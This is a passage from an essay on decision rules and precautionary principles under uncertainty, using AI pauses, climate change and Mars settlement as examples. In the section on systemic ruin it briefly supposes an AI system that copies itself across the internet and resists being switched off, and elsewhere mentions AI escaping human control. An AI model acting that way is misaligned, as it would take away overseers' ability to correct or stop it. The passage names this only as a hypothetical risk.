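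A pause in AI development is one of the hard cases, but the long-run effects of going ahead quickly are just as obscure. Anyone who rejects a pause because of cluelessness should therefore also reject Cowen's advice to "take the plunge". Cluelessness is less of a problem for precautions that work directly. For example, a hospital with backup generators can keep treating patients after a cyberattack or a storm, and it is hard to think of a comparably strong reason to expect the generators to cause a disaster.

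### What to count as a loss

The test also depends on whether *L* includes future generations. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint, examines estimates that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth ten quadrillion lives. These estimates assume 10²⁴ future lives that are good on average. The preprint also covers the case where we have no idea whether the distant future will be good or bad on balance. If we treat both as equally likely, the distant future has an expected value of zero, and only the people the disaster would kill count. The same cut in risk is then worth only about 80 lives, and some global health charities would do more good for the money.

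Treating a good and a bad future as equally likely applies the principle of indifference, which led to contradictory probabilities for the colour of a book. It is also a strong conclusion to draw from the poor record of long-range forecasts. But even someone who thinks the two futures are equally likely has reason to prevent extinction, because it would kill everyone alive now. Reducing the risk from 1% to 0.9% would save about eight million of them in expectation.

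The case for a settlement off Earth depends almost entirely on this question. A self-sustaining town of 10,000 on Mars would protect about one in 800,000 of the people alive today, so nearly all its value as insurance against a disaster on Earth would come from the survivors' descendants.

Weighing a precaution should also include the benefits that people miss while they wait. A reader commenting on *Wizards and prophets of AI* was willing to accept a 1% risk of AI killing everyone if it would take 50 years to reduce the risk to 0.1%, because so many people would die in the meantime. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the reduction would save about 74 million lives in expectation. About 60 million people die each year, or three billion over 50 years. If having AI earlier would prevent more than 2.5% of those deaths, waiting would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

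The answer changes if the risk is high and falls quickly. A five-year delay that cut the risk from 10% to 5% would save 410 million lives in expectation. That is more than the 300 million people who would die during the delay, so the delay would be worth it even if AI could have prevented all those deaths. The reader thought the actual risk was far above 1% and would vote to pause. Neither calculation includes future generations, and both assume that the delay lowers the risk.

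### When damage grows faster than its cause

Uncertainty about the size of a cause can raise the expected harm, even if we know exactly how much harm each size would do. Suppose the damage from global warming is the square of the temperature rise. A certain rise of 3°C does 9 units of damage. An even chance of 1°C or 5°C has the same average rise, but its expected damage is (1 + 25)/2, or 13. The expected square is the square of the average plus the variance, so more uncertainty around the same average always raises the expected damage. If damage were proportional to the rise, uncertainty around the same average would not change the expected damage.

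A limited capacity to cope has a similar effect. A country that can retrain two million workers a year has a place for everyone if AI displaces exactly two million. If AI is equally likely to displace none or four million, the average number displaced is still two million, but on average one million people miss out on retraining.

The effect reverses when the damage levels off. An AI system powerful enough to kill everyone could do no more harm if it were twice as powerful, but people might survive if it were half as powerful. So someone whose central estimate is close to the worst possible outcome should become less pessimistic as she becomes less certain.

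Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, criticised economists for choosing a damage formula out of habit. Most of their models multiply consumption by 1/(1 + γ*T*²), where *T* is the temperature rise and γ is a constant chosen to match a modest loss at 2–3°C. If we choose γ so that a 3°C rise costs 2% of consumption, a 10°C rise costs about 18% and a 20°C rise about 48%. The world has not been that hot for hundreds of millions of years, and nobody has data on how an economy would function at such temperatures. Under this formula, damage stops accelerating with temperature once a quarter of consumption is gone, so an economist who relies on it could badly understate the worst outcomes.

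### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman, a Harvard economist, proved what he called the dismal theorem. Under his assumptions, there is no upper limit on how much people should give up now to have slightly more consumption in a future that might include a catastrophe.

The proof combines two ideas, one of which is that extra consumption is worth more to people who have less. Economists use a number called relative risk aversion to measure how quickly its value rises as consumption falls, and a common estimate is 2. If it is 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable.

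We also have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data. If outcomes follow a bell curve and we know its width, extreme outcomes quickly become so improbable that we can ignore them. If we don't know the width, we have to average over many bell curves, some very wide. The result looks almost the same in the middle but has a "fat tail", meaning the probability of extreme outcomes falls much more slowly. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount removes it.

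Suppose an extra unit of consumption is worth four times as much whenever consumption halves. If each further halving is only an eighth as likely as the one before, it adds half as much to the expected value of an extra unit, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … comes to 2. But if each further halving is half as likely as the one before, it adds twice as much, and the sum 1 + 2 + 4 + … grows without limit.

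Weitzman did not think that society should give up everything. He removed the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, equivalent to death, based on how much people would pay to reduce a small risk of dying. The result then depends heavily on the value placed on civilization, which nobody knows. In his example, people value civilization at 1,000 times a person's annual consumption, and they would give up 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. At 100 times, roughly what studies find for a single human life, they would give up 33%.

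He described the theorem as a "generalized precautionary principle" for situations in which losses have no clear limit. It doesn't apply to a technology that could harm only one part of the economy. He listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen other possible catastrophes, but climate change worried him most. He assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming over about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and admitted that these were extremely crude guesses. Climate scientists have since narrowed the estimates he started from. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that doubling carbon dioxide would very likely cause 2°C to 5°C of warming.

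### Nordhaus's reply

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, the Yale economist Nordhaus (2010) accepted that extreme events can matter a great deal but thought the dismal theorem needed very strong assumptions. He used earthquakes to show when it applies. Suppose officials plan for earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, and decide to ban buildings within 100 metres of a fault. They then repeat the analysis with rarer, larger earthquakes. If the safe distance eventually settles at some value, they have a policy, even if the rare earthquakes changed it a lot. If the distance keeps growing, to 200, 400, 1,000 metres and beyond, they have no best policy, and this is the only case the theorem describes.

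Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem contains no policies. If an asteroid might destroy civilization but nothing could stop it, the expected loss could be infinite without affecting what anyone should do. In the break-even formula, *r* would be zero. Weitzman asked how to compare the worst outcomes of climate change with those of proposed solutions, such as nuclear power or deliberately cooling the planet. The same question arises for AI if, as Cowen hopes, it could help prevent other catastrophes.

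Nordhaus estimated the size of the tail from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He concluded that the theorem would apply only if relative risk aversion were at least 4, well above the usual estimate of 2. His draft seems to contain a small error. The exponent he estimated describes the chance of falling below a given level, but his formula requires the probability density at that level. Correcting this lowers the threshold to about 3. For the very worst falls it would be about 2.4, with a large margin of error, so the data don't safely rule the theorem out.

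These data may also be a poor guide to a global catastrophe, because a country that collapses can get food and loans from its neighbours, but in a global collapse no outside country could provide them.

Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of the criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He accepted that Nordhaus had a valid point about how to combine climate studies, but he found even a 2% chance of 10°C of warming disturbing. He also noted that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his own models, so if it gives absurd results for extreme losses, that is a problem for those models too. In a later exchange, Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the mathematics.

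That seems the right way to read the theorem. It doesn't determine how much to spend, and there is nothing for AI like the 22 climate studies Weitzman started from. But the theorem is a good reason not to leave out the worst outcomes just because their probabilities are small and imprecise.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

One of Nordhaus's objections is that if zero consumption is infinitely bad, we should be willing to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the probability of an impact were 10^−1,000,000. Nobody would pay that much to avoid so small a risk, and it is hard to believe that anybody should.

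The break-even formula can cause a similar problem without any infinities. If a precaution costs 1 and removes 10% of a loss of 10¹⁵, it is worth taking at any probability above one in a hundred trillion. Whoever described the largest loss could then decide how the budget is spent. Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem in a 2009 dialogue in which an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger keeps increasing the reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

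One solution, suggested by Nordhaus, is to limit how bad a loss can be. With Weitzman's higher figure for the value of civilization, people would give up 83% of consumption to avoid a 0.5% risk, but only about 0.1% to avoid a one-in-a-million risk. However, a limit on losses makes us indifferent to additional victims once the loss is close to that limit.

Another solution is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. But people can get below any threshold by dividing a risk into smaller pieces. A one-in-a-million risk each day seems negligible, yet over 10,000 days, or about 27 years, it adds up to a 1% risk.

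Another, simpler reply to the mugger is that at such low probabilities, we usually have no evidence that the proposed action would help rather than harm. A different stranger might reward Pascal for refusing, for example. Astronomers who track an asteroid, by contrast, know which way to push it. A tiny probability deserves more attention when someone can explain how the precaution would work.

The objection has much less force against people who worry about AI, because few of them rely on tiny probabilities. Even the tournament superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% is higher than many of the fire risks that people insure their houses against. At 0.38%, a precaution that removed a tenth of a loss of 1,000 would have an expected benefit of 0.38, so it would be worth taking at a cost of 0.3 but not at a cost of 1.

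An individual donor might still have only a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of making the difference between survival and extinction. But if a million donors each reduced the risk by that much, together they would reduce it by one percentage point. To reject the whole effort, we would need a reason to think that it wouldn't work or would cost too much, and the small size of each donor's contribution doesn't give us one.

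## Choosing a rule for deciding when probabilities are disputed

A break-even test requires a probability, and informed people's estimates of the risk from AI differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choices like this. Some require no probabilities, while others use a range of them.

To compare the rules, suppose a government has to decide about a new technology that may turn out to be harmless or dangerous. It can allow the technology, allow it with safeguards, or forgo it. The payoffs are invented, and higher is better.

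| Option | If harmless | If dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 100 | −1,000 |
| Go ahead with safeguards | 90 | −410 |
| Forgo | 0 | 0 |

The safeguards cost 10 if the technology is harmless and avoid a loss of 590 if it is dangerous.

### Expected value with a best guess

If *p* is the probability that the technology is dangerous, going ahead has an expected payoff of 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, or 100 − 1,100*p*. With safeguards the expected payoff is 90 − 500*p*, and forgoing the technology always gives 0.

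| Probability of danger | Go ahead | Safeguards | Forgo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 85 | 0 |
| 5% | 45 | 65 | 0 |
| 10% | −10 | 40 | 0 |
| 20% | −120 | −10 | 0 |

Going ahead has the highest expected value when the chance of disaster is below about 1.7%. Safeguards are best between that and 18%, and forgoing is best above 18%. If we apply these payoffs to AI, going ahead is best according to the median superforecaster's estimate in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (0.38%), while safeguards are best according to the median AI expert's (3%).

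The philosopher John Broome thinks policymakers should make their best guess at the probabilities and maximise expected value anyway. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, explain why many policy analysts disagree. A policy that is best under one guess may be terrible under other probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. In our example, someone who guesses 1% goes ahead because going ahead is worth 4 more than using safeguards. If the true figure is 10%, going ahead is worth 50 less. She could average the two probabilities, but she would need to know how much weight each deserves.

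### Maximin and minimax regret

Some probabilities seem too arbitrary to use. *‘We simply do not know’* quotes the social theorist Jon Elster, who said that one could get a political scientist to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but doubted that anyone would act on the number.

The maximin rule avoids such numbers. Under it, we choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes in our example are −1,000, −410 and 0, so we forgo the technology. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the rule in a 1950 book and thought it generally reasonable when the probabilities are unknown or don't exist.

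The main objection to maximin is that it ignores everything except the worst outcomes. If the technology would be worth a million when harmless, and safeguards reduced the possible loss to 1, we would still have to forgo it. We would also have to forgo it if we knew that the chance of harm was one in a billion.

Maximin's recommendation also depends heavily on the assumption that forgoing the technology is safe. Suppose that without it, people might suffer a disaster worth −500 that it would have prevented. The worst outcome of forgoing is now worse than that of using safeguards, so maximin favours safeguards.

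People with different values may also disagree about the zero payoff. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) points out that Nick Bostrom's influential definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. A billion years of sustainable and fair life on Earth without major technical progress would therefore count as an existential catastrophe. Someone who accepts this would give a permanent ban on AI or space settlement a large negative payoff. Cremer and Kemp think few people share this view, though they acknowledge that researchers have done little to find out. The definition gives much less reason to object to a delay, since a delay isn't permanent.

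Some risk managers use worst cases without following maximin. According to weeatquince, banks now compare risks mainly by how large they are and how vulnerable the business is to them. Managers describe the worst case without precautions and the worst case with them, then decide whether they can accept the second. In our example, they would decide whether they could accept a loss of 410. This method lets managers use their judgment about benefits, but they still have to choose which disasters to consider.

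Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage discussed in 1954, takes missed benefits into account. The regret of an option is how much worse its outcome is than that of the best option in the same situation. Under this rule, we choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Option | Regret if harmless | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
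| Safeguards | 10 | 410 | 410 |
| Forgo | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Under minimax regret, we would also forgo the technology. But if both gains in the first column of payoffs were ten times as large, the largest regret from forgoing it would be 1,000, and we would choose safeguards instead. Under maximin, we would still forgo it.

A problem with this rule is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose someone proposes a reckless version of the technology that pays 500 if harmless and −2,000 if dangerous. We would reject it because its largest regret is 2,000. But its possible gain raises the largest regret from forgoing the technology to 500, while the largest regret from safeguards stays at 410. We would then switch from forgoing the technology to safeguards because of a proposal we had rejected.

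### Maximin expected value

People who can't agree on one probability may still agree on a range. Under maximin expected value, we calculate each option's expected payoff for every probability in the range and choose the option whose lowest expected payoff is highest.

*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) shows what conditions a person's preferences must meet for her to follow this rule. It starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People can win $100 by guessing the colour of a ball drawn from either urn. They typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on the first urn.

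No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains these preferences. Someone who prefers the first urn when betting on red must think the chance of red in the second is below 50%. If she also prefers the first urn when betting on black, she must think the chance of black in the second is below 50% too, but the two chances have to add up to 100%. Suppose instead that she treats any chance of red from 40% to 60% as possible. Her lowest expected winnings from the second urn are then $40 for either colour, compared with $50 from the first.

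Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet five conditions acts as if she had a set of probabilities and judged each option by its lowest expected utility across that set. One condition is that she doesn't dislike hedging. If she finds two bets equally attractive, she must find a mixture of them at least as attractive. For example, betting half on red and half on black from the second urn guarantees $50, which is more than the $40 that either bet alone is worth to her. The theorem derives her set of probabilities from her existing preferences, so it can't help her decide which probabilities belong in the set.

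In our example, the choice depends on the upper end of the probability range. If the danger could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the lowest expected payoffs are −10 for going ahead, 40 for safeguards and 0 for forgoing the technology, so we choose safeguards. If the range extends to 30%, those payoffs become −230, −60 and 0, so we forgo the technology.

The bottom of the range makes no difference here, because going ahead and using safeguards both do worst at the top. Raising the bottom from 0.1% to 9% would change neither decision, even though it would mean much stronger evidence of danger. With our payoffs, the rule favours safeguards if we use the range covered by the middle half of the tournament's AI experts, 0.25% to 12%, but forgoing AI if we add Scott Alexander's 33%. A committee that used the rule would therefore give great power to whoever decides whether the most worried person's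 estimate is reasonable.

Mogensen and Thorstad make this objection more generally. When there are more than two possible outcomes, one policy could do much better than another across all the moderate probabilities and still lose because it does slightly worse at an extreme. A rule named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz uses a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected payoffs. With equal weights, we would choose safeguards for both ranges in our example, but we would still ignore everything between the extremes.

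A more permissive rule allows any option that is best for at least one probability in the range. If the range runs from 0.1% to 30%, this rule allows all three options. It comes closest to letting people do as they like because they are uncertain, but it doesn't give them a reason to go ahead, since it permits a ban on the same grounds.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on bad outcomes. One person lacks precise probabilities and assumes the unfavourable ones. Another gives bad outcomes extra weight even when she knows their probabilities. If both want to forgo a technology and new research then shows that the probability of harm is exactly 5%, the first person now has a reason to accept the technology with safeguards, while the second may still refuse. It helps to find out which kind of disagreement underlies a dispute about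 precaution before commissioning research to settle it.

### Robust satisficing

We could set a standard and choose the option that meets it under the widest range of circumstances, rather than look for the best option. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, called this robust satisficing and proposed it for situations where trying to maximise expected value would be self-deception.

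Suppose we require an expected payoff of at least 30. Going ahead meets this standard if the danger is at most about 6.4%, safeguards meet it up to 12%, and forgoing never meets it. We therefore choose safeguards, and raising the top of the range from 10% to 30% doesn't change our choice.

However, the result depends on the standard. If we require only that the expected payoff not be negative, forgoing qualifies at every probability, so the rule selects it whenever the range we consider extends above 18%. If we consider every probability from 0 to 100%, any standard between 0 and about 82 favours safeguards, and a higher standard favours going ahead, provided some option can meet it. Someone who wants a particular answer can choose the standard that produces it, so people should agree on the standard before they see the results.

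Mogensen and Thorstad worry that the rule also reintroduces probabilities implicitly. To decide which range is widest, we need a way to measure width. Treating every percentage point as equally important looks much like treating each as equally probable. If we have probabilities for the probabilities, we can average them into a single probability and just use expected value.

How we measure the range of probabilities can change the decision. The operations researcher Martin Starr proposed choosing the option that is best over the largest share of the range. If the range runs from 0.1% to 30%, safeguards are best for about 16 percentage points, forgoing for 12 and going ahead for fewer than 2, so we would choose safeguards. But if we measure in multiples, we would go ahead, because going ahead is best over a 17-fold increase in danger, from 0.1% to 1.7%, and safeguards over only an 11-fold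 increase. With our standard of 30, the choice of scale makes no difference, because safeguards are good enough at every probability where going ahead is.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest, in reply to the worry about hidden probabilities, that the whole range may be the right response to weak evidence and that no single probability in it may be the correct one. If so, measuring parts of the range doesn't assign those parts a probability of being correct. Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that everyone will accept this reply, partly because policy analysts often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists.

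They also defend the idea of "good enough" by comparing it to voting, with each probability in the range as a voter. Under Starr's rule, every voter chooses one favourite, so similar candidates can split the vote. Suppose we add stricter safeguards that yield 84 if the technology is harmless and −356 if it is dangerous. The original safeguards are now best for about 8 percentage points of the range and the stricter ones for 9, so forgoing the technology wins with 11, and a more detailed list of safeguards has led to a ban.

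Robust satisficing is more like an election in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Both kinds of safeguards meet the standard of 30 up to about 12%, and including one doesn't reduce the other's votes. This works only if the standard is fixed. Lempert and colleagues at RAND usually judge an option by its regret, so that decision-makers don't look foolish in hindsight, but regret changes whenever someone adds a better alternative. Mogensen and Thorstad also argue that a fixed standard suits catastrophes better. Runaway warming that made Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nothing could have prevented it.

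Nobody has good evidence that robust satisficing leads to better results over the long run, because people haven't used it for long enough. For now, the case for it depends mostly on how convincing its reasoning is.

| Rule | Danger from 0.1% to 10% | Danger from 0.1% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value at the midpoint | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| Maximin | Forgo | Forgo |
| Minimax regret | Forgo | Forgo |
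| Maximin expected value | Safeguards | Forgo |
| Robust satisficing, with a standard of 30 | Safeguards | Safeguards |

Safeguards do well in this table because they are cheap and prevent most of the loss. If they prevented only a tenth of it, the case for them would be much weaker.

### Precautionary principles

Governments rarely adopt any of these rules by name, but many have signed agreements containing a precautionary principle, a rule that lets or requires people to act against a serious threat before anyone has proved the harm.

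The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", it rules out using a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective steps to protect the environment. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, contrasts this with the 1998 Wingspread Statement, which calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even if science has not fully established some of the causes.

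Rio's version is weak because it only rules out a bad excuse for doing nothing. Stronger versions require action. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* gives an example from the risk researcher Terje Aven, who would require people either to take precautions or to drop the activity, and who doesn't limit the precautions to cost-effective ones.

Critics call the weak version trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. But people do make the mistake it forbids, as when the doctors in Alexander's Covid example treated a lack of studies as reassurance.

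The Rio principle was about the environment, but its reasoning also applies to AI. Loss of control over AI could be irreversible, and some precautions, such as research on making AI controllable, cost little compared with what is at stake. The principle would therefore support such research, but it wouldn't settle whether a costly pause is justified. For a settlement on Mars, the wording best fits the risk of contamination. Microbes from Earth could permanently spoil the search for Martian life. That is a reason to search carefully before people arrive, but not to ban settlement forever.

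### Sunstein's objection to strong versions

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that strong precautionary principles forbid every option, including doing nothing. Regulations can cause harm too, so a principle that forbids any option that might be seriously harmful can rule out the precautions it requires.

Both of our main examples have this problem. Developing AI quickly might lead to human extinction, but a pause might let a less careful developer take the lead or delay cures for diseases. Sending families to Mars might harm their children, but keeping everyone on Earth leaves humanity exposed to a disaster here. If we applied a strong precautionary principle to all these possibilities alike, we would have to reject both options in each pair.

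Steel considers several replies and finds them inadequate:

- We could require a minimum amount of evidence before the principle applies. But the harm from the precaution might meet that requirement too.
- We could consider only the danger that prompted the decision. When a surgeon prescribes antibiotics to prevent an infection, for example, we would ignore the risk of creating resistant bacteria. Steel sees no good reason to ignore a serious side effect.
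- We could say that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. But a government that imposes a regulation is also acting, so this could count against the regulation.

Rupert Read, a British philosopher, answers the objection in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*. He points out that staying at home for ever to avoid traffic isn't cautious, because a lack of exercise is dangerous too, so we should ask what is cautious on balance. This is sensible, but it requires comparing the dangers on each side, and the advice to be cautious doesn't include a method for doing that.

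The precautionary principle still has problems when it is stated precisely. The philosopher Martin Peterson studied a version with two parts. If one option is more likely than another to lead to catastrophe, we must reject that option. If two options are equally likely to lead to catastrophe, we must treat them as equally good. Suppose two AI programmes each have a 1% chance of catastrophe. The first has a 60% chance of curing a disease and the second has a 39% chance, and otherwise neither achieves anything. This version of the principle treats them as equally good, although the first is clearly better.

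A defender could drop the second part and choose between such programmes by their benefits. But the first part would still require us to give up any benefit, however large, to avoid the smallest increase in the chance of catastrophe. Some defenders reply that Peterson's results don't apply under deep uncertainty. But Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) shows that the conflict remains even when some likelihoods and values can't be compared.

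### Conditions for a stronger principle

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tries to avoid absurd results by limiting when we should use maximin. As Steel describes it, Gardiner's principle requires a precaution when:

1. we know nothing about the probabilities of the possible outcomes;
2. the precaution ensures that we avoid catastrophe;
3. the precaution costs very little;
4. every alternative might lead to catastrophe.

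The payoffs in our example fail the third condition, because forgoing the technology could mean a loss of 100. A ban on fast AI development would fail it too, if AI could bring large medical or economic benefits. It may also fail the second condition, since a ban in one country wouldn't stop developers elsewhere. People dispute whether we know enough about AI to use probabilities, but settling that dispute wouldn't be enough to satisfy Gardiner's conditions.

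For space settlement, we have to specify whether the precaution is banning settlements or building one as insurance against a disaster on Earth. To justify a ban, we would have to show that every attempt to build a settlement might cause a global catastrophe, which is hard to do. Building a settlement as insurance would be extremely expensive and would protect very few of the people alive today.

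Steel argues that Gardiner's conditions make the choice too easy. Suppose going ahead would gain only 1, no safeguards are available, and the possible loss is still 1,000. Maximizing expected value would also mean forgoing the technology unless the probability of that loss was below about 0.1%. Because the rules mostly agree in such cases, we can't use them to decide which rule to follow when precautions are expensive. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects that ordinary precautions in navigation match our intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does, and that we can't rank such practices from weak to strong.

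Steel thinks the solution is proportionality, which means matching the precaution to the threat. For him, this requires a precaution to be consistent, meaning that the version of the precautionary principle that justifies it does not also forbid it. Among consistent precautions, he says we should prefer the least costly.

Suppose our version of the principle forbids any option that could plausibly cause a loss of more than 500. This excludes going ahead but allows both safeguards and forgoing. Safeguards sacrifice less of the benefit, so we choose them. If the limit were 400, we would have to forgo the technology. If forgoing could also plausibly cause a loss of 600, a limit of 400 would exclude every option, and we would need to revise the principle.

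Fast AI development can meet the harm condition of such a principle, because many experts consider extinction a serious possibility. But a pause passes the consistency test only if it doesn't create a similar risk. Anyone proposing a pause therefore needs to explain how it would prevent careless developers from taking the lead. Security testing before a company releases a system passes more easily, since it is hard to describe an equally plausible way for the testing to cause a catastrophe. A small research base on Mars would probably not trigger the principle for people on Earth, though the risks to children would need a separate principle.

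In a 2014 paper, Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues restricted the precautionary principle to systemic ruin, meaning harm that can spread through a whole system and that the system can't recover from. They thought ordinary risk management was enough for local harm, even when severe. They treated ruin differently because later gains can't make up for it. A gambler can recover from many small losses, but if he keeps making bets that each have even a small chance of ending the game permanently, he will almost certainly be ruined.

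Taleb and his colleagues applied the precautionary principle to genetically modified crops, because genes and farming methods can spread around the world, but not to nuclear power, whose accidents they considered more local. A 2016 review by the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops then on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones. Taleb's group could reply that a few decades of safe use can't rule out a rare ecological disaster. But nobody could rule out such a disaster for many conventional farming methods either, so the group needs to show why modified crops pose a special danger.

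An AI system that could copy itself across the internet and resist being switched off would meet their condition. A faulty system for sorting job applications wouldn't, because people could switch it off and compensate those it harmed. Fast AI development as a whole meets the condition only if it could realistically produce a system of the first kind, and people disagree about whether it could. The failure of a Mars settlement would be terrible for the settlers but wouldn't ruin humanity. However, a settlement able to redirect asteroids could ruin humanity by sending one toward Earth.

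Read argues that when a threat could be indefinitely bad, greater uncertainty strengthens the case for action, because the less we know, the worse the worst case could be. On this view, a climate sceptic who distrusts the models should want stronger precautions. The argument works if the uncertainty makes severe harm more likely, but doubts about a model can also lower a high estimate of harm. It is also strongest when a risky activity offers little benefit, which few people would say about AI.

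### Which possibilities to admit

None of these rules justifies ignoring a serious threat because nobody knows how likely it is. Maximising expected value can favour going ahead, but only when someone judges the danger to be small enough. Going ahead merely because the probability is unknown leaves the danger out of the calculation.

But considering one more possibility can change the choice under several of these rules. Under maximin, a single new disaster can reverse the choice, however unlikely it is. A single high estimate of a disaster's probability can do the same under maximin expected value. If the principle of Taleb and his colleagues applies only to ruin, people will argue about whether ruin is possible.

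Hopster, who defends a precautionary principle for climate policy, notes that scholars agree a threat must be realistic, not just imaginable, to justify precaution. Drawing that line is much harder. Counting only harms that have already happened would exclude every unprecedented danger. Almost anything would qualify, including the possibility that banning AI will somehow cause human extinction, if the only requirement were that nobody can disprove it.

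A more useful test is to ask what steps would lead from the decision to the harm, and to check whether any of them conflicts with what we know. We should hold both sides to this standard. A company that says a pause would let a rival take over should name the rival and explain how the rival would catch up, and a campaigner who says AI could escape human control should explain what abilities the AI would need and why people couldn't stop it in time.

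## Deciding when to prepare and which preparations to choose

Most decisions about precaution aren't final. A government that can't decide this year whether to require safeguards can usually return to the question next year, when it may know more about the danger but will have less time to prepare for it.

### What we gain by keeping a choice open

Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until we know more. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and Claude Henry's papers from the same year studied decisions that people can postpone but not undo, such as clearing a forest. Environmental economists then took up the idea of option value.

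Suppose farming the land would be worth 100, while preserving the forest would be worth either 160 or 20, with equal probability, depending on whether its plants turn out to be medically useful. Preserving it has an expected value of 90, so a planner who had to choose today should clear it for farming. But suppose a survey will show within a year whether the plants are useful, and farming would be worth 90 if she started then. If she waits, she will preserve the forest if it is worth 160 and clear it otherwise, for an expected value of (160 + 90)/2, or 125. The option value of waiting is 125 − 100, or 25.

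Without the survey, waiting would give her only 90. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, stresses that delay gains us nothing if it won't reduce our ignorance. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a text on economic modelling, has a formula for this in a simple climate problem. A planner must decide how far to cut emissions without knowing how much warming they cause. If she can learn first, she saves

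α²(*V*₀ − *V*₁)/4θ

Here *V*₀ and *V*₁ are the variances of her estimate before and after learning, α is the damage per degree of warming, and θ sets the cost of cutting emissions. If she learns nothing, the two variances are equal and she saves nothing. Learning nothing is a real possibility with AI, because four months of discussion in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament hardly changed either side's estimates. Evidence from new AI systems might change them more.

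Researchers have found both small and large option values. According to the OECD chapter, a study of Costa Rican forests found that option value justified preserving more forest, but mattered considerably less than how much people valued the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the cost of committing now, without another year to learn, was more than 75% of what people would pay for cleaner water.

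Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Much of what we learn about AI comes from building and testing more capable systems, so a complete halt would delay some of the knowledge people hope to gain by waiting. Expecting to learn more also does not always justify greater caution today. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) found that it does so for every kind of information only if people's preferences belong to a restricted class.

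### When acting and waiting are both hard to undo

Pindyck (2006) explained in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* that irreversibility can favour either acting or waiting. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke can't get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. But there is also reason to act, because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years and extinct species don't return.

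Economists disagree about which effect is usually larger. Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, wrote that the irreversible costs of a policy often outweigh irreversible environmental damage. The modelling text concludes that, with realistic figures for climate change, lasting damage typically matters more, which supports a carbon tax soon. It adds that waiting can be best if we learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while acting early is better if we learn slowly and might soon cross a dangerous threshold. Pindyck agreed that an unknown threshold favours earlier action but doubted that we can use this to decide how much to do, and asked whether countries should cut their emissions to 1930 levels.

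Some decisions about AI are easy to reverse, while others are impossible to reverse. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers people need to run it, can't take them back once others have copied them. If it waits six months, it can still publish them, although it won't recover the lost sales and its users won't recover the lost benefits. Delaying therefore keeps the company's options open. In other cases, keeping options open can require spending money early. For example, a government can choose whether to carry out AI inspections only if it has already trained inspectors.

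In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that while a technology is new, people could change it easily but don't know what changes it needs. By the time they find out, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission, early in the history of the car, which thought the most serious problem with cars was dust from untarred roads.

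Collingridge's dilemma is an argument against waiting for certainty, but also against writing detailed rules too early. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies whose mistakes people can easily correct once they discover them. The dilemma is also less severe when we already know some of what we will need. For example, governments will want to know what the most capable AI systems can do, whichever danger from AI turns out to matter most.

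### How long a preparation takes

A preparation's lead time, the time from starting it to having it ready, can be very long. London's Thames Barrier began operating in 1982, 29 years after the flood that prompted it.

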